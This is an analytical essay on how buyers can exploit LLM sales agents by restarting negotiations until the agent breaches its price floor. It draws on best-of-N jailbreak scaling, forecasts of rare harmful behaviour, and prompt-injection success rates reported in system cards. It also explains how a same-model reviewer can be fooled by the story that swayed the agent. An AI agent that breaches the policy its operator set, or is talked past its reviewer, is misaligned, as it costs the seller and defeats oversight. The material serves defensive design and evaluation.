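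All three rows describe the same agent. An attack success rate for bargaining means little unless we know what price counts as a success, and even then the rate doesn't measure the size of the loss.

Judging whether an answer is harmful is also much less reliable than comparing prices. In Biroli's experiments, one automatic judge labeled 4.4% of the answers harmful, while another labeled only 0.3% of them harmful. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's positive verdicts and 79% of the second's. Errors like these may explain some of the disagreement about the shape of jailbreak curves.

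A buyer can also learn more from a price than an attacker can from a refusal. A flat refusal doesn't show whether the attempt came close, but a buyer who is usually offered $950 and gets $905 after mentioning a rival shop has a reason to mention the shop again. The method Hughes and colleagues tested doesn't use such clues, so its results may understate what a buyer who learns between sessions could achieve.

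### Negotiations take many turns

Each attempt in the jailbreaking experiment was one message followed by one answer. A negotiation may run to ten or twenty messages on each side, and the agent can give way in any of its replies. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of breaching its floor in each of ten replies, the breach rate per session would be about 1%. Measuring only the first reply would give a rate about ten times lower.

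Longer sessions also take more effort, but the buyer doesn't have to finish them. Suppose that in 90% of sessions the agent's first reply is firm and no breach follows. In the other 10%, the first reply is hesitant, and one in ten of those sessions ends in a breach. The overall breach rate is again 1%.

A buyer who completes every ten-reply session needs about 1,000 replies to get one breach. A buyer who leaves whenever the first reply is firm needs only about 190. (These figures are invented, and a real agent's first reply may be a much poorer guide to what follows.)

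The number of sessions, N, is an incomplete measure of the buyer's effort because two buyers with the same N may have sent very different numbers of messages. In the jailbreaking experiment, N always counts the same thing.

Many turns also make it harder to keep p constant. Hughes and colleagues changed each request at random, without looking at earlier answers. A buyer, however, responds to what the agent writes. With the same agent and item, a good negotiator may have a much higher breach rate than a poor one, so a rate measured with one buyer program may not apply to another.

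### Concessions that may never happen

The exponential formula approaches 100% for any p above zero as the number of sessions grows. If p is zero, opening more sessions doesn't help. p could be zero if ordinary program code checks every sale and rejects any price below the floor. The agent might still write "$850" in the chat, but the buyer could not buy at that price.

Such items limit the share of a catalogue that buyers can breach. If code protected half the items in the Beta example and the rates for the rest stayed the same, buyers with 1,000 sessions per item would breach about 39% of the catalogue instead of 78%, and more sessions could never raise that share above 50%.

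An outside observer can't easily tell whether a concession is impossible or merely rare. In best-of-N attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 of the 159 requests still hadn't worked after 10,000 attempts each. At the usual 95% confidence level, 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.03% per attempt.

Hughes and colleagues at first assumed that requests that had never worked never would, and their forecasts for several models came out too low. They then gave those requests small positive probabilities. This improved the forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text, but in tests with images it made the forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro too high by 32 and 26 percentage points. An observer who sees only refusals cannot reliably choose between the two assumptions. A seller who can inspect the checkout code can sometimes tell whether a request that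 has always failed could ever work.

### The seller still has to honour the offer

A $700 offer is only a promise, which the seller may try to withdraw whether or not the law allows it, while an attacker who gets harmful instructions from a chatbot has them as soon as they appear on the screen.

If the seller decided each case separately and honoured half of the breaches, the buyer in the running example would need 138 sessions instead of 69 for an even chance of a successful purchase. But sellers are more likely to apply one policy to every case. If there is a 50% chance that this seller cancels every sale below the floor, 100 sessions give the buyer a 32% chance of keeping a $700 purchase, and no number of sessions can raise that chance above 50%.

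## Why a score per conversation understates the risk

A seller would probably test an agent by averaging the results of several sessions. That average describes what a customer who opens one session can expect. In the running example, the agent stays at or above its price floor in 99% of sessions and its final offers average $947.50, but a buyer who opens 100 sessions and keeps the best offer would pay $774 on average.

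A seller who watches only the average could easily miss the breaches, because they lower it by only $2.50, from $950 to $947.50. The agent's final offers have a standard deviation of about $38, so the average of a 300-session test will typically be off by about $2.20 by chance. Anyone who read the list of 300 prices would immediately notice the $700 offers.

A seller's exposure is the expected loss from a buyer who makes a given number of attempts. In the running example, the exposure measured against the floor is $2 if the buyer opens one session (1% of $200) and $127 if the buyer opens 100 (63.4% of $200).

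Exposure also depends on how breaches are spread across scenarios. Suppose agent D breaches its floor in 0.2% of sessions in every scenario. Agent E breaches its floor in 44% of sessions in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, for an average of 4.4%. In a single session, D is on average 22 times less likely to breach its floor. But after 100 sessions in each scenario, buyers would get at least one breach from D in about 18% of scenarios and from E in 10%.

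Both agents are invented, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a real example in *Depth, Not Breadth*. A jailbreak defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts did no better over 100 attempts than one that stopped 95.6%.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a seller runs 300 test sessions and sees no breaches. The highest breach rate that is still plausible follows in three steps.

1. If the breach rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance that all 300 end without a breach is (1 − p)^300.
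2. By the usual 95% standard, the seller rules out any p that would give a clean test less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining p therefore satisfies (1 − p)^300 = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/300, or 1%.

After n sessions without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The agent in the running example would pass a 300-session test about one time in twenty, and a buyer who opens 100 sessions with it has a 63% chance of a breach.

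In general, if a seller runs n test sessions without a breach, the chance of a breach for a buyer who opens N sessions could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(N/n). This bound depends only on the ratio of N to n, and it is 95% when the buyer opens as many sessions as the seller tested.

| Clean test sessions | Highest breach rate still plausible | Chance of a breach in 100 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
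| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

At ten cents a session, the 5,840 sessions in the last row would cost $584. A seller with expensive goods or a large stock could afford that, but judging by the average, far fewer test sessions would seem to be enough.

The 63% is an upper bound, not a forecast. Unlike the bound, a forecast depends on what the seller believed about the breach rate before the test. A seller who considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after 300 clean sessions, put the chance of at least one breach in the next 100 sessions at 25%. A seller who started from the Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution in the catalogue example would put it at 12%.

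The bound also applies only to what the seller tested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model, prompts, tools and memory used in each trial, so that researchers can trace a changed result to its cause. A seller who updates the model or rewrites the system prompt has a new agent, and the 300 clean sessions are weak evidence about it. The paper also notes that the standard formulas for repeated trials assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A test shop that sells its only bicycle in the third session would violate this assumption.

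Spreading the test over many scenarios also has a drawback. If the seller runs one session in each of 300 scenarios and finds no breaches, they can put the average breach rate at no more than about 1%, but a scenario with a 50% breach rate had an even chance of going unnoticed. If they run all 300 sessions in one scenario instead, they learn a good deal about it and nothing about the others.

### At least one success, or all of them

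Researchers who test AI agents use two standard measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which suits a programmer who can check ten attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, which suits a company whose agent will handle the same request from ten customers who all expect it to work.

τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k. Each task has a simulated customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as returning an order, and the agent gets tools for looking up and changing the shop's records. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to testing reliability, partly because agents in such jobs make realistic mistakes, including breaking the company's policies.

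GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt but had only a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had had a 61% success rate, the chance of eight successes would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Newer models show the same gap on other tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had each model attempt 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest chance of succeeding all 20 times, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, at 58.31%, but second on all 20, at 46.89%.

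The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) tested models on 25 banking tasks, eight times each. In one setting, the Gemini model completed more tasks at least once than the Opus model did (19 versus 17), but Opus completed six tasks every time and Gemini completed none every time.

If success for a seller agent means staying within the seller's policy, pass^k is the chance that the agent never breaches the policy in k sessions. In the running example, this is 36.6% for 100 sessions. If success instead means a breach, as a buyer would define it, pass@k is the chance of at least one breach, which is the remaining 63.4%.

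A seller has to be careful with these definitions. If success means staying within policy, an agent that breaches it in half its sessions scores 99.9% on pass@10.

The value of k should also match the number of sessions a buyer might open. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses three trials. The agent in the running example would get through three sessions without a breach 97% of the time, but eight sessions only 92% of the time and 20 sessions only 82%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the single-attempt score, too often from a single run.

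### Choosing a measure

The next table applies several measures to the agent in the running example.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average final offer | What will a customer with one session pay? | $947.50 |
| Share of sessions within policy | How often does a single session avoid a breach? | 99% |
| All k sessions within policy | How often will a buyer with k sessions find no breach? | 36.6% for k = 100 |
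| Breach rate at N | How often will a buyer with N sessions get at least one breach? | 63.4% for N = 100 |
| Expected best price at N | What will a buyer with N sessions pay on average? | $774 for N = 100 |
| Sessions to the first breach | How many attempts does a breach take? | 100 on average |
| Cost of the first breach | How much must a buyer spend to get one? | $10 at ten cents a session, $500 at $5 |

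The expected best price is probably the most useful single figure for a seller, because it reflects both how often the agent breaches its floor and by how much. It requires a guess about N, so the seller should calculate it for several values, such as 1, 10 and 100.

The cost of a breach shows whether a buyer has any reason to try. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the cost per success must include the failed attempts. A seller can estimate this cost by dividing what all the test sessions would have cost a buyer by the number of breaches. If 300 test sessions produce no breach, the seller knows only that a breach probably takes at least 100 sessions on average.

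All of these figures can come from one set of test sessions. Suppose a test of 300 sessions contains three breaches. Putting the observed rate of 1% into the at-least-one formula gives a 63.4% chance of a breach in 100 sessions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a better estimate, which considers every possible group of 100 sessions from the 300 and finds the share of groups with at least one breach:

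1 − (200 × 199 × 198)/(300 × 299 × 298) = 70.5%

This estimate is right on average over repeated tests. The simpler calculation is too low on average, because the chance of at least one breach rises more and more slowly as p increases. An overestimate of p therefore raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

The seller can use the same grouping to calculate the expected best price, by multiplying each price by its chance of being the best in a group and adding up the results. In a random group of 100 of the 300 sessions, the cheapest offer has a one in three chance of being the best, the second cheapest has a 22% chance, and the third cheapest has a 15% chance. In this test, those three offers are the breaches, and together they would carry 70.5% of the weight in the expected price.

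Grouping can't produce a figure for more sessions than the seller ran. After a test with no breaches, it also gives a breach chance of zero for any N, although the rule of three allows a chance of up to 63% for 100 sessions.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

A seller may want to predict the results of 1,000 sessions per item without paying to run them all. Jailbreak researchers have two methods for this kind of forecast.

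Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution to describe how success rates vary among requests. They make n attempts at each request, find the values of α and β that best explain the number of successes, and extend the curve to N attempts:

share still unbroken at N = share still unbroken at n × (n/N)^α

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The largest error among the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was about six points.

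A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the at-least-one formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its estimates were too low in 11 of the 12 cases because it treats a request that has never worked as having no chance of working later, as the first forecasts by Hughes and colleagues did.

Feng and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to succeed on 95% of requests. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They have released software that makes both kinds of forecast.

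The method assumes that attempts are independent and that future cases resemble the tested ones. It also assumes the Beta shape, which may not hold for very large numbers of attempts, given Biroli's results.

The short formula needs a correction for a catalogue where breaches are rare. If breach rates follow Beta(0.5, 49.5), buyers breach 43% of items in 100 sessions each. From that figure, the formula predicts 82% after 1,000 sessions, but the exact answer is 78%. The formula is accurate when n is much larger than β. Feng and colleagues usually found β below 2 for jailbreaks, but rare breaches imply a larger β. Their correction adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N, which brings the forecast to 78%.

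If the seller's test contains no breaches, the best-fitting breach rate is zero, and so is the forecast. A seller with a very good agent may therefore have only the rule of three to extrapolate from.

The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) can work without any observed failures. Jones and colleagues wrote many queries asking for dangerous information and measured each one's chance of producing it. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure chances far too small to show up in a sample of replies.

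The forecast is for the most dangerous query among n. According to extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest probabilities p often follow a regular pattern as n grows. Here, −ln(p) for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger n.

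Suppose (with invented numbers) that a seller tries different opening messages. The best of 100 openings leads to a breach in 0.1% of sessions, and the best of 1,000 does so in 1%. This tenfold increase in openings cuts −ln(p), where p is the breach rate, from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two-thirds of its previous value. If the next tenfold increase cuts it by the same ratio, to 3.07, the best of 10,000 openings should have a breach rate of about 4.6%. The best of 100,000 should reach about 13%.

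When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether a danger is remote, but too imprecise for estimating its size. If the forecast breach rate is 1%, the true rate could be 10% or 0.1%, so a buyer might need ten sessions on average or a thousand.

The Beta method estimates how many items will be breached after N sessions each, so it suits a population of buyers who each pick an item and repeat one approach. The extreme-value method suits a buyer who tries thousands of openings to find the best one. A seller worried about a single item and a single approach can measure p directly instead.

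Both would be harder to apply to bargaining than to jailbreaks. A seller with access to token probabilities could pause a conversation at "The lowest I can go is $" and read the chance of each price below the floor. But the chance of a breach over a whole session also depends on what the agent and the buyer wrote earlier, so the seller would have to run full sessions. Testing 100 openings with 100 sessions each would take 10,000 sessions, or $1,000 at ten cents each.

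Neither method accounts for a buyer who learns from earlier sessions, and both would need a separate forecast for each price that matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and nobody has tried either method on negotiations, so a seller who uses them should check a few forecasts against longer tests.

### What AI companies report

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. Recent cards often include results for repeated attempts, mostly at jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file the agent will read.

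The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every case had had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, so a forecast based on the single-attempt figure alone would have been far too high.

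In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, when the agent operated a graphical interface, one kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a coding environment, it failed in all 200 attempts. By the rule of three, 200 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt.

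Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For its tougher tests, which give an attacker 200 attempts at each scenario, the card lists both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

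In the coding test with extra safeguards switched on, 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios. The 2.05% figure alone doesn't show that nearly half the scenarios failed. Assuming the same rate in every scenario would overstate the risk, predicting failures in 98% of them.

The two columns can rank models differently. When the agents operated a graphical interface, 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 0.18% against Claude Opus 5. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 came in two scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 came in one. Anthropic rightly cautions that, with so few successes, the difference in attempt rates is within the noise.

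OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests jailbreaks that take several messages by giving the model credit at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. For hidden instructions in third-party content, however, it reports an average per query, which was 99.79%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

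A seller who builds an agent on one of these models can't convert such figures into a breach rate, because giving too large a discount is a different failure from obeying a hidden instruction. But a seller, or a company that supplies negotiating agents, could still use the cards as a template and report the share of sessions with a breach next to the share of scenarios breached in 200 sessions, along with the lowest price in each.

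### When the average is good enough

Most customers open one session and accept or refuse the offer. The average per conversation is the right figure for them, and a seller should use it to forecast next month's revenue.

The reply is correct as long as few buyers open many sessions. If 1% of the customers in the running example open 100 sessions each and everyone else opens one, the average sale price falls from $947.50 to about $945.76. A seller could reasonably ignore a loss of $1.74 per sale. If 10% of customers do it, the average falls to about $930.

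Anthropic likewise describes its own test of 200 attempts per scenario as deliberately harsh, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. A buyer is better placed than most of these attackers, because anyone who wants to shop can use the seller's live agent.

The average of all final offers can't show whether repeat buyers have arrived. In the 1% case, they would account for about half of all sessions. The agent would treat those sessions like any others, so the average offer would stay at $947.50 and only the prices of completed sales would fall.

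The number of buyers who open many sessions may also depend on the agent. These buyers do best with agents whose offers vary widely. Average scores don't measure that variation, so a seller who uses them to choose an agent may attract more of these buyers than it would expect from past sales.

The seller can calculate what share of repeat buyers would change which agent is the better choice. Agent C has a higher average than the steadier agent A but occasionally offers $700. It earns $9.90 more than A from each customer who opens one session and about $106 less from each who opens 100, so C is the better choice if repeat buyers make up less than about 8.6% of sales. The share is counted in units because a reseller who buys ten items at $700 loses the seller ten times as much as one who buys a single item.

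## What a seller can change so that restarting stops paying

A buyer's gain from 100 sessions depends on several things the seller can change: how often the agent goes below its floor, how widely its authorised offers vary, how many sessions the buyer can open and at what cost, and whether the seller has to honour the best offer.

The table applies the main measures to the running example. Its prices are calculated because nobody has tested these measures against a buyer who restarts. The calculations assume that whenever code or a reviewer blocks a breach, the agent makes an ordinary offer between $900 and $1,000 instead.

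| Measure | Quantity it changes | Expected best price, 1 session | Expected best price, 100 attempts | Main cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $947.50 | $774 | None |
| Review by the same model, catching 90% of breaches | Breach rate | $949.75 | $882 | Some false alarms |
| Floor in code | Breach rate | $950 | $901 | Almost none |
| Floor in code and a fixed schedule ending at $950 | Spread of offers | $950 | $950 | No individual bargains |
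| Floor in code and one stored quote per customer | Spread of offers | $950 | $950, or $901 with 100 aliases | A poor first quote lasts |
| Floor in code and three sessions per customer | Number of sessions | $950 | $925, or $901 with 34 aliases | Signing in before bargaining |

### Floors in ordinary code

A seller can make a $700 sale impossible by moving the $900 floor from the system prompt into ordinary program code. One design has four steps.

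1. The agent chats freely, but it can make an offer only by sending the item, the price and any extras to the seller's software.
2. The software subtracts the cost of the extras from the price and compares the result with the floor.
3. If the result is at or above the floor, the software saves the offer and shows the customer a button to accept it. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent has to propose something else.
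4. The checkout sells only at saved prices.

The comparison gives the same result no matter how many sessions a buyer opens. A programmer can test it with two prices, $899 and $900, whereas a seller needs about 6,000 sessions without a breach to rule out a breach rate above 0.05% in a language model.

The code has to cover everything of value that the agent can give away. In Project Vend, refunds and store credits rose while discounts fell. If a $900 floor applies only to price, an agent could sell at $900 and add $150 in credit. Some promises, such as free repairs for life, are hard to price, so the safest rule lets the agent offer extras only from a fixed list. The seller must also enter the floor correctly, because if someone types $90 instead of $900, the code will allow any price down to $90 until somebody notices.

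A buyer can still get closer to the floor price by opening more sessions. The expected best price is $950 with one session, $910 with nine and $901 with 99. If each session costs ten cents, the buyer's best plan is now 31 sessions instead of 299, with an expected total cost of about $906.

A persistent buyer therefore pays roughly the floor price. A seller who meant $900 as a last resort for reluctant customers might want to raise the floor. With a floor of $930 and offers spread evenly up to $1,000, the lowest offer in 99 sessions is $930.70 on average. But the seller then loses every customer who would have paid between $900 and $929 at most.

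### Review by the same model

A seller might instead ask a language model to review each offer before the buyer sees it. If the review catches 90% of breaches, a breach rate of 1% falls to 0.1%. But a buyer can still get a breach through by opening more sessions, because the agent's offer and the reviewer's verdict both vary at random from one session to the next.

With the review in place, the buyer needs 693 sessions for an even chance of a breach, up from 69. At ten cents a session, getting a breach costs $100 on average instead of $10, which is still less than the $200 it saves compared with buying at the floor. The review would have to catch at least 95% of breaches to make holding out for one unprofitable.

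The average catch rate can also be misleading. A reviewer might stop nine kinds of breach every time but never the tenth, such as a discount for an invented family emergency, and a buyer who discovered this could use it in every session. The risk is greater when the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and reads the same conversation, since a story that gets the agent to offer a discount may well get the reviewer to approve it. Showing the reviewer only the proposed terms and the seller's policy should help, because it keeps the story out of the reviewer's input.

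Model review is still useful for terms that code can't judge. The seller can save each verdict, so that once the reviewer has refused free repairs on an item, later sessions get the same refusal. A person can decide the doubtful cases, but if the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of proper offers, one honest customer in fifty has to wait for that person.

### Making offers more alike

Once code enforces the floor, the buyer can still gain by restarting because offers vary between $900 and $1,000. A fixed concession schedule removes that variation. The software might open at $1,000 and drop to $980, $965 and then $950 as the buyer keeps asking, while the language model only puts those prices into words. Zhang and colleagues divided the work this way for the simulated opponent in their experiment. Anyone who asks three times gets $950, and starting a second session can't get a lower price.

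The schedule also removes much of the reason for bargaining, because the seller can no longer charge an eager customer $990 or drop to $910 to save a sale. After a few customers have compared offers, everyone will ask three times, and a fixed price of $950 would serve the seller just as well.

A more flexible schedule is easier to exploit. If the price drops faster for buyers who claim to have little money, buyers will make that claim, and they only have to learn once that it works. It is safer to tie discounts to facts the buyer can't make up, such as the quantity ordered or how long the item has been in stock.

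The seller can store each customer's first quote. In the first session the agent bargains as usual, and the software saves its final price under the customer's name and the item. When the customer returns, the agent gets the saved price and may not go below it. Different customers can still pay different prices, but none of them can get a lower price by restarting. The seller still needs the code floor, because if the agent offers too low a price in the first session, such as $700, the software will save that price.

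Quotes have to expire eventually, and each time one does, the buyer can get another. If quotes last a week, a buyer who can wait four weeks gets five, each lapsing before the next arrives. Choosing well among them lowers the expected price modestly, from $950 to about $922.

An honest customer whose first conversation went badly may be stuck with a $995 quote and buy elsewhere. The seller could let an employee reconsider the quote once, but that risks bringing back the problem of the airline caller who keeps calling until a sympathetic employee answers.

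Setting the temperature to zero also makes offers more alike, but a buyer can get around it by rewording the opening.

### Limits on the number of sessions

Sellers can also directly limit N, the number of sessions. They might require an account before bargaining or set a rate limit, which caps how many sessions one account or network address can open in a given period. A cooldown makes the customer wait between sessions. With a code floor and one session a day, a buyer who needs the item within a week gets seven sessions and expects to pay $912.50. Another option is shared memory, which gives the agent a record of earlier conversations.

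All of these changes depend on recognising the customer, and new identities are easy to create. CarEdge sells an AI negotiator to American car buyers. Each of its agents sets up its own email address and phone number before contacting dealers (Smith, 2025, *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*). The dealer doesn't learn the buyer's real details until the buyer is ready to purchase.

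CarEdge presents the aliases as protection against spam calls, and its agents use them to request quotes from dealerships, not to reopen talks with a dealer who has refused. But software built the same way could get around a dealer's limit of one negotiation per email address. By September 2025, about two months after launch, CarEdge reported more than 2,000 paying customers and over 10,000 deployments, roughly five per customer. Its chief executive, Zach Shefska, puts the average saving at more than $1,000.

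CarEdge charges $40 for a month's access, and Shefska told Smith that the fee is meant to keep people who are only testing the technology from flooding dealers. It may well do that, but it doesn't limit a serious buyer, who pays nothing extra for further use that month.

If the seller allows only one session per identity, a buyer needs a new alias for each restart, and the price of the alias adds to the cost of the session. In the running example without a code floor, a buyer stops holding out for a breach once a session costs more than $2. If computing costs ten cents per session, an alias therefore has to cost more than $1.90. Sessions have to cost far more to stop buyers from restarting for a better ordinary offer. With a code floor, a buyer who has been offered $1,000 saves $50 on average by trying once more, so a session would have to cost $50 to stop every restart.

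In a related trick, which auction theorists call false-name bidding, one person enters an auction under several names. In some auctions for several items, each winner pays only what their presence costs the other bidders. Suppose Alice would pay $100 for a pair of chairs and Bob would pay $80, and neither wants a single chair. If both bid honestly, Alice wins. But Bob could enter as two people who each bid $90 for one chair, and their $180 total would beat Alice's bid. If one of Bob's identities were absent, the best outcome for the remaining bidders would be worth $100 (Alice gets the pair). With that identity present, they get $90, so each identity pays $10 and Bob gets both chairs for $20.

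An auction or pricing rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using extra names. Posted prices and stored quotes for each item are false-name-proof if they are the same for all customers. Storing a separate quote for each customer is not, because a buyer with ten names can collect ten quotes and expects to pay $909. The more a seller's prices depend on the customer, the more the seller needs to know the customer's identity.

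The seller could ask for a payment card before bargaining and sell only to the person named on it, since extra cards are harder to get than extra email addresses. That would stop most casual aliases, but it would also turn away honest shoppers who want to hear a price before they give their card details.

Even a perfect limit per person doesn't stop buyers from learning from one another. CarEdge's software learns from each negotiation, according to Smith. If a service like this found that one approach gets a seller's agent down to $900, its next customer could start with that approach.

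### Schemes for identifying agents

Several groups are trying to make software identify itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, September 2026) is a draft internet standard that lets an automated visitor sign each request with a cryptographic key. The website looks up the matching public key and checks that the request comes from the operator it names. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), adds a public description of the visitor, including its purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

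These signatures identify the operator of the software, not the shopper who sent it. If a million people use the same company's assistant, all their sessions could carry that company's signature. A seller could cap the company's total traffic, but a cap low enough to stop one buyer's hundred sessions would also turn away other customers.

The Personal Agent Protocol comes closer to letting sellers count shoppers. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Meta announced it in October 2026, and its backers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. The shopper normally signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may only view the account or also make changes. The company decides which agents to admit, and a single session can follow the shopper across its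 website, software interfaces and conversations. Sellers may have to support more than one protocol, because Stripe and Shopify already take part in a rival one run by Visa.

A seller could use this sign-in to attach a stored quote to an account. But *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, notes that an agent can check stock or ask about returns without signing in. If the seller's agent also discussed prices with these guests, a buyer could restart as a new guest each time. The seller could prevent this by answering anyone's questions but bargaining only with signed-in buyers. Even then, the protocol verifies an account, so a buyer who holds several could restart with another one.

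The schemes also can't identify software that poses as a person. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser did neither and that Amazon couldn't tell the browser's activity from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

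### Retailers that block agents

Some retailers try to keep shopping agents out. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). eBay has banned agents that place orders without human review since February 20, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*.

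Shopify has welcomed Muse, while Amazon has taken the other side. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) explains that retailers like Amazon want human visitors because they can show them ads and might sell them something extra. None of these companies has given restarted negotiations as a reason.

Blocking agents would still make restarting more expensive, because a person would have to spend time on each chat instead of running a ten-cent software session. In the running example, a buyer who values the time for each chat at $5 expects to spend about $924 in total, compared with $710 for one who uses software. But the seller would also lose the honest customers who shop through agents, and that group is likely to grow.

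The law offers American retailers limited help with enforcement. On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon's site. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers under the main federal anti-hacking law, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon directly. A company whose agent ran on its own servers and connected to the shop from there might lose a similar case.

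The ruling came at a preliminary stage and left open claims for breach of a website's terms of service. A seller could therefore add a session limit to its terms and try to enforce it as a contract. On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

### Deposits, delays and monitoring

A deposit makes restarting expensive without requiring the seller to identify buyers. Suppose the seller takes $20 before each session, deducts it from the price if the customer buys, and keeps it otherwise. With a price floor enforced in code and a cost of ten cents per session, the buyer should accept the first offer below about $963, which takes 1.6 sessions on average. The buyer then spends about $943 in total, including lost deposits, compared with about $904 without the deposit.

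An honest customer who can't agree on a price also loses the $20 deposit. Someone who can pay at most $920 will get an offer above that limit 80% of the time. The seller can't fix this by refunding people who walk away, because a buyer who restarts also walks away. Deposits therefore suit expensive goods and business contracts better than a shop where most visitors are only curious.

Delays are gentler, but buyers can easily avoid them by running sessions in parallel. If the agent waits ten minutes before its final offer, 100 sessions in a row take almost 17 hours, but 100 simultaneous sessions still take ten minutes. A delay works only if the seller also limits how many sessions one buyer can hold at once, which again requires the seller to identify buyers.

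A buyer using aliases can't hide the total number of sessions about an item. If a bicycle usually attracts three negotiations a day, the seller's software can stop bargaining after the twentieth and quote a fixed price until the next day. In the running example without a code floor, cutting the buyer's sessions from 100 to 20 reduces the chance of a breach that day from 63% to 18%. The limit does little to prevent ordinary discounts, since 20 sessions are enough to find an authorised price of about $905.

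The seller should also watch for a growing gap between the average offer and the average sale price. However, a patient buyer can stay under any daily threshold, and ordinary demand for a popular item can exceed it. A rival could also open 20 sessions each morning to make the seller stop bargaining.

### Whether a low offer binds the seller

A seller can also try to make breaches of the floor worthless by refusing to honour them. The cleanest way is to set terms before bargaining starts, under which the agent gives only quotes and no sale exists until the seller confirms the order. In common-law countries, a buyer who accepts a quote under these terms is making an offer, which the seller is free to refuse. If the code that enforces the floor also confirms orders, honest customers wait only a second or two.

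A seller who skips this step may have to argue about it afterwards. The best-known decision on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could book at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission".

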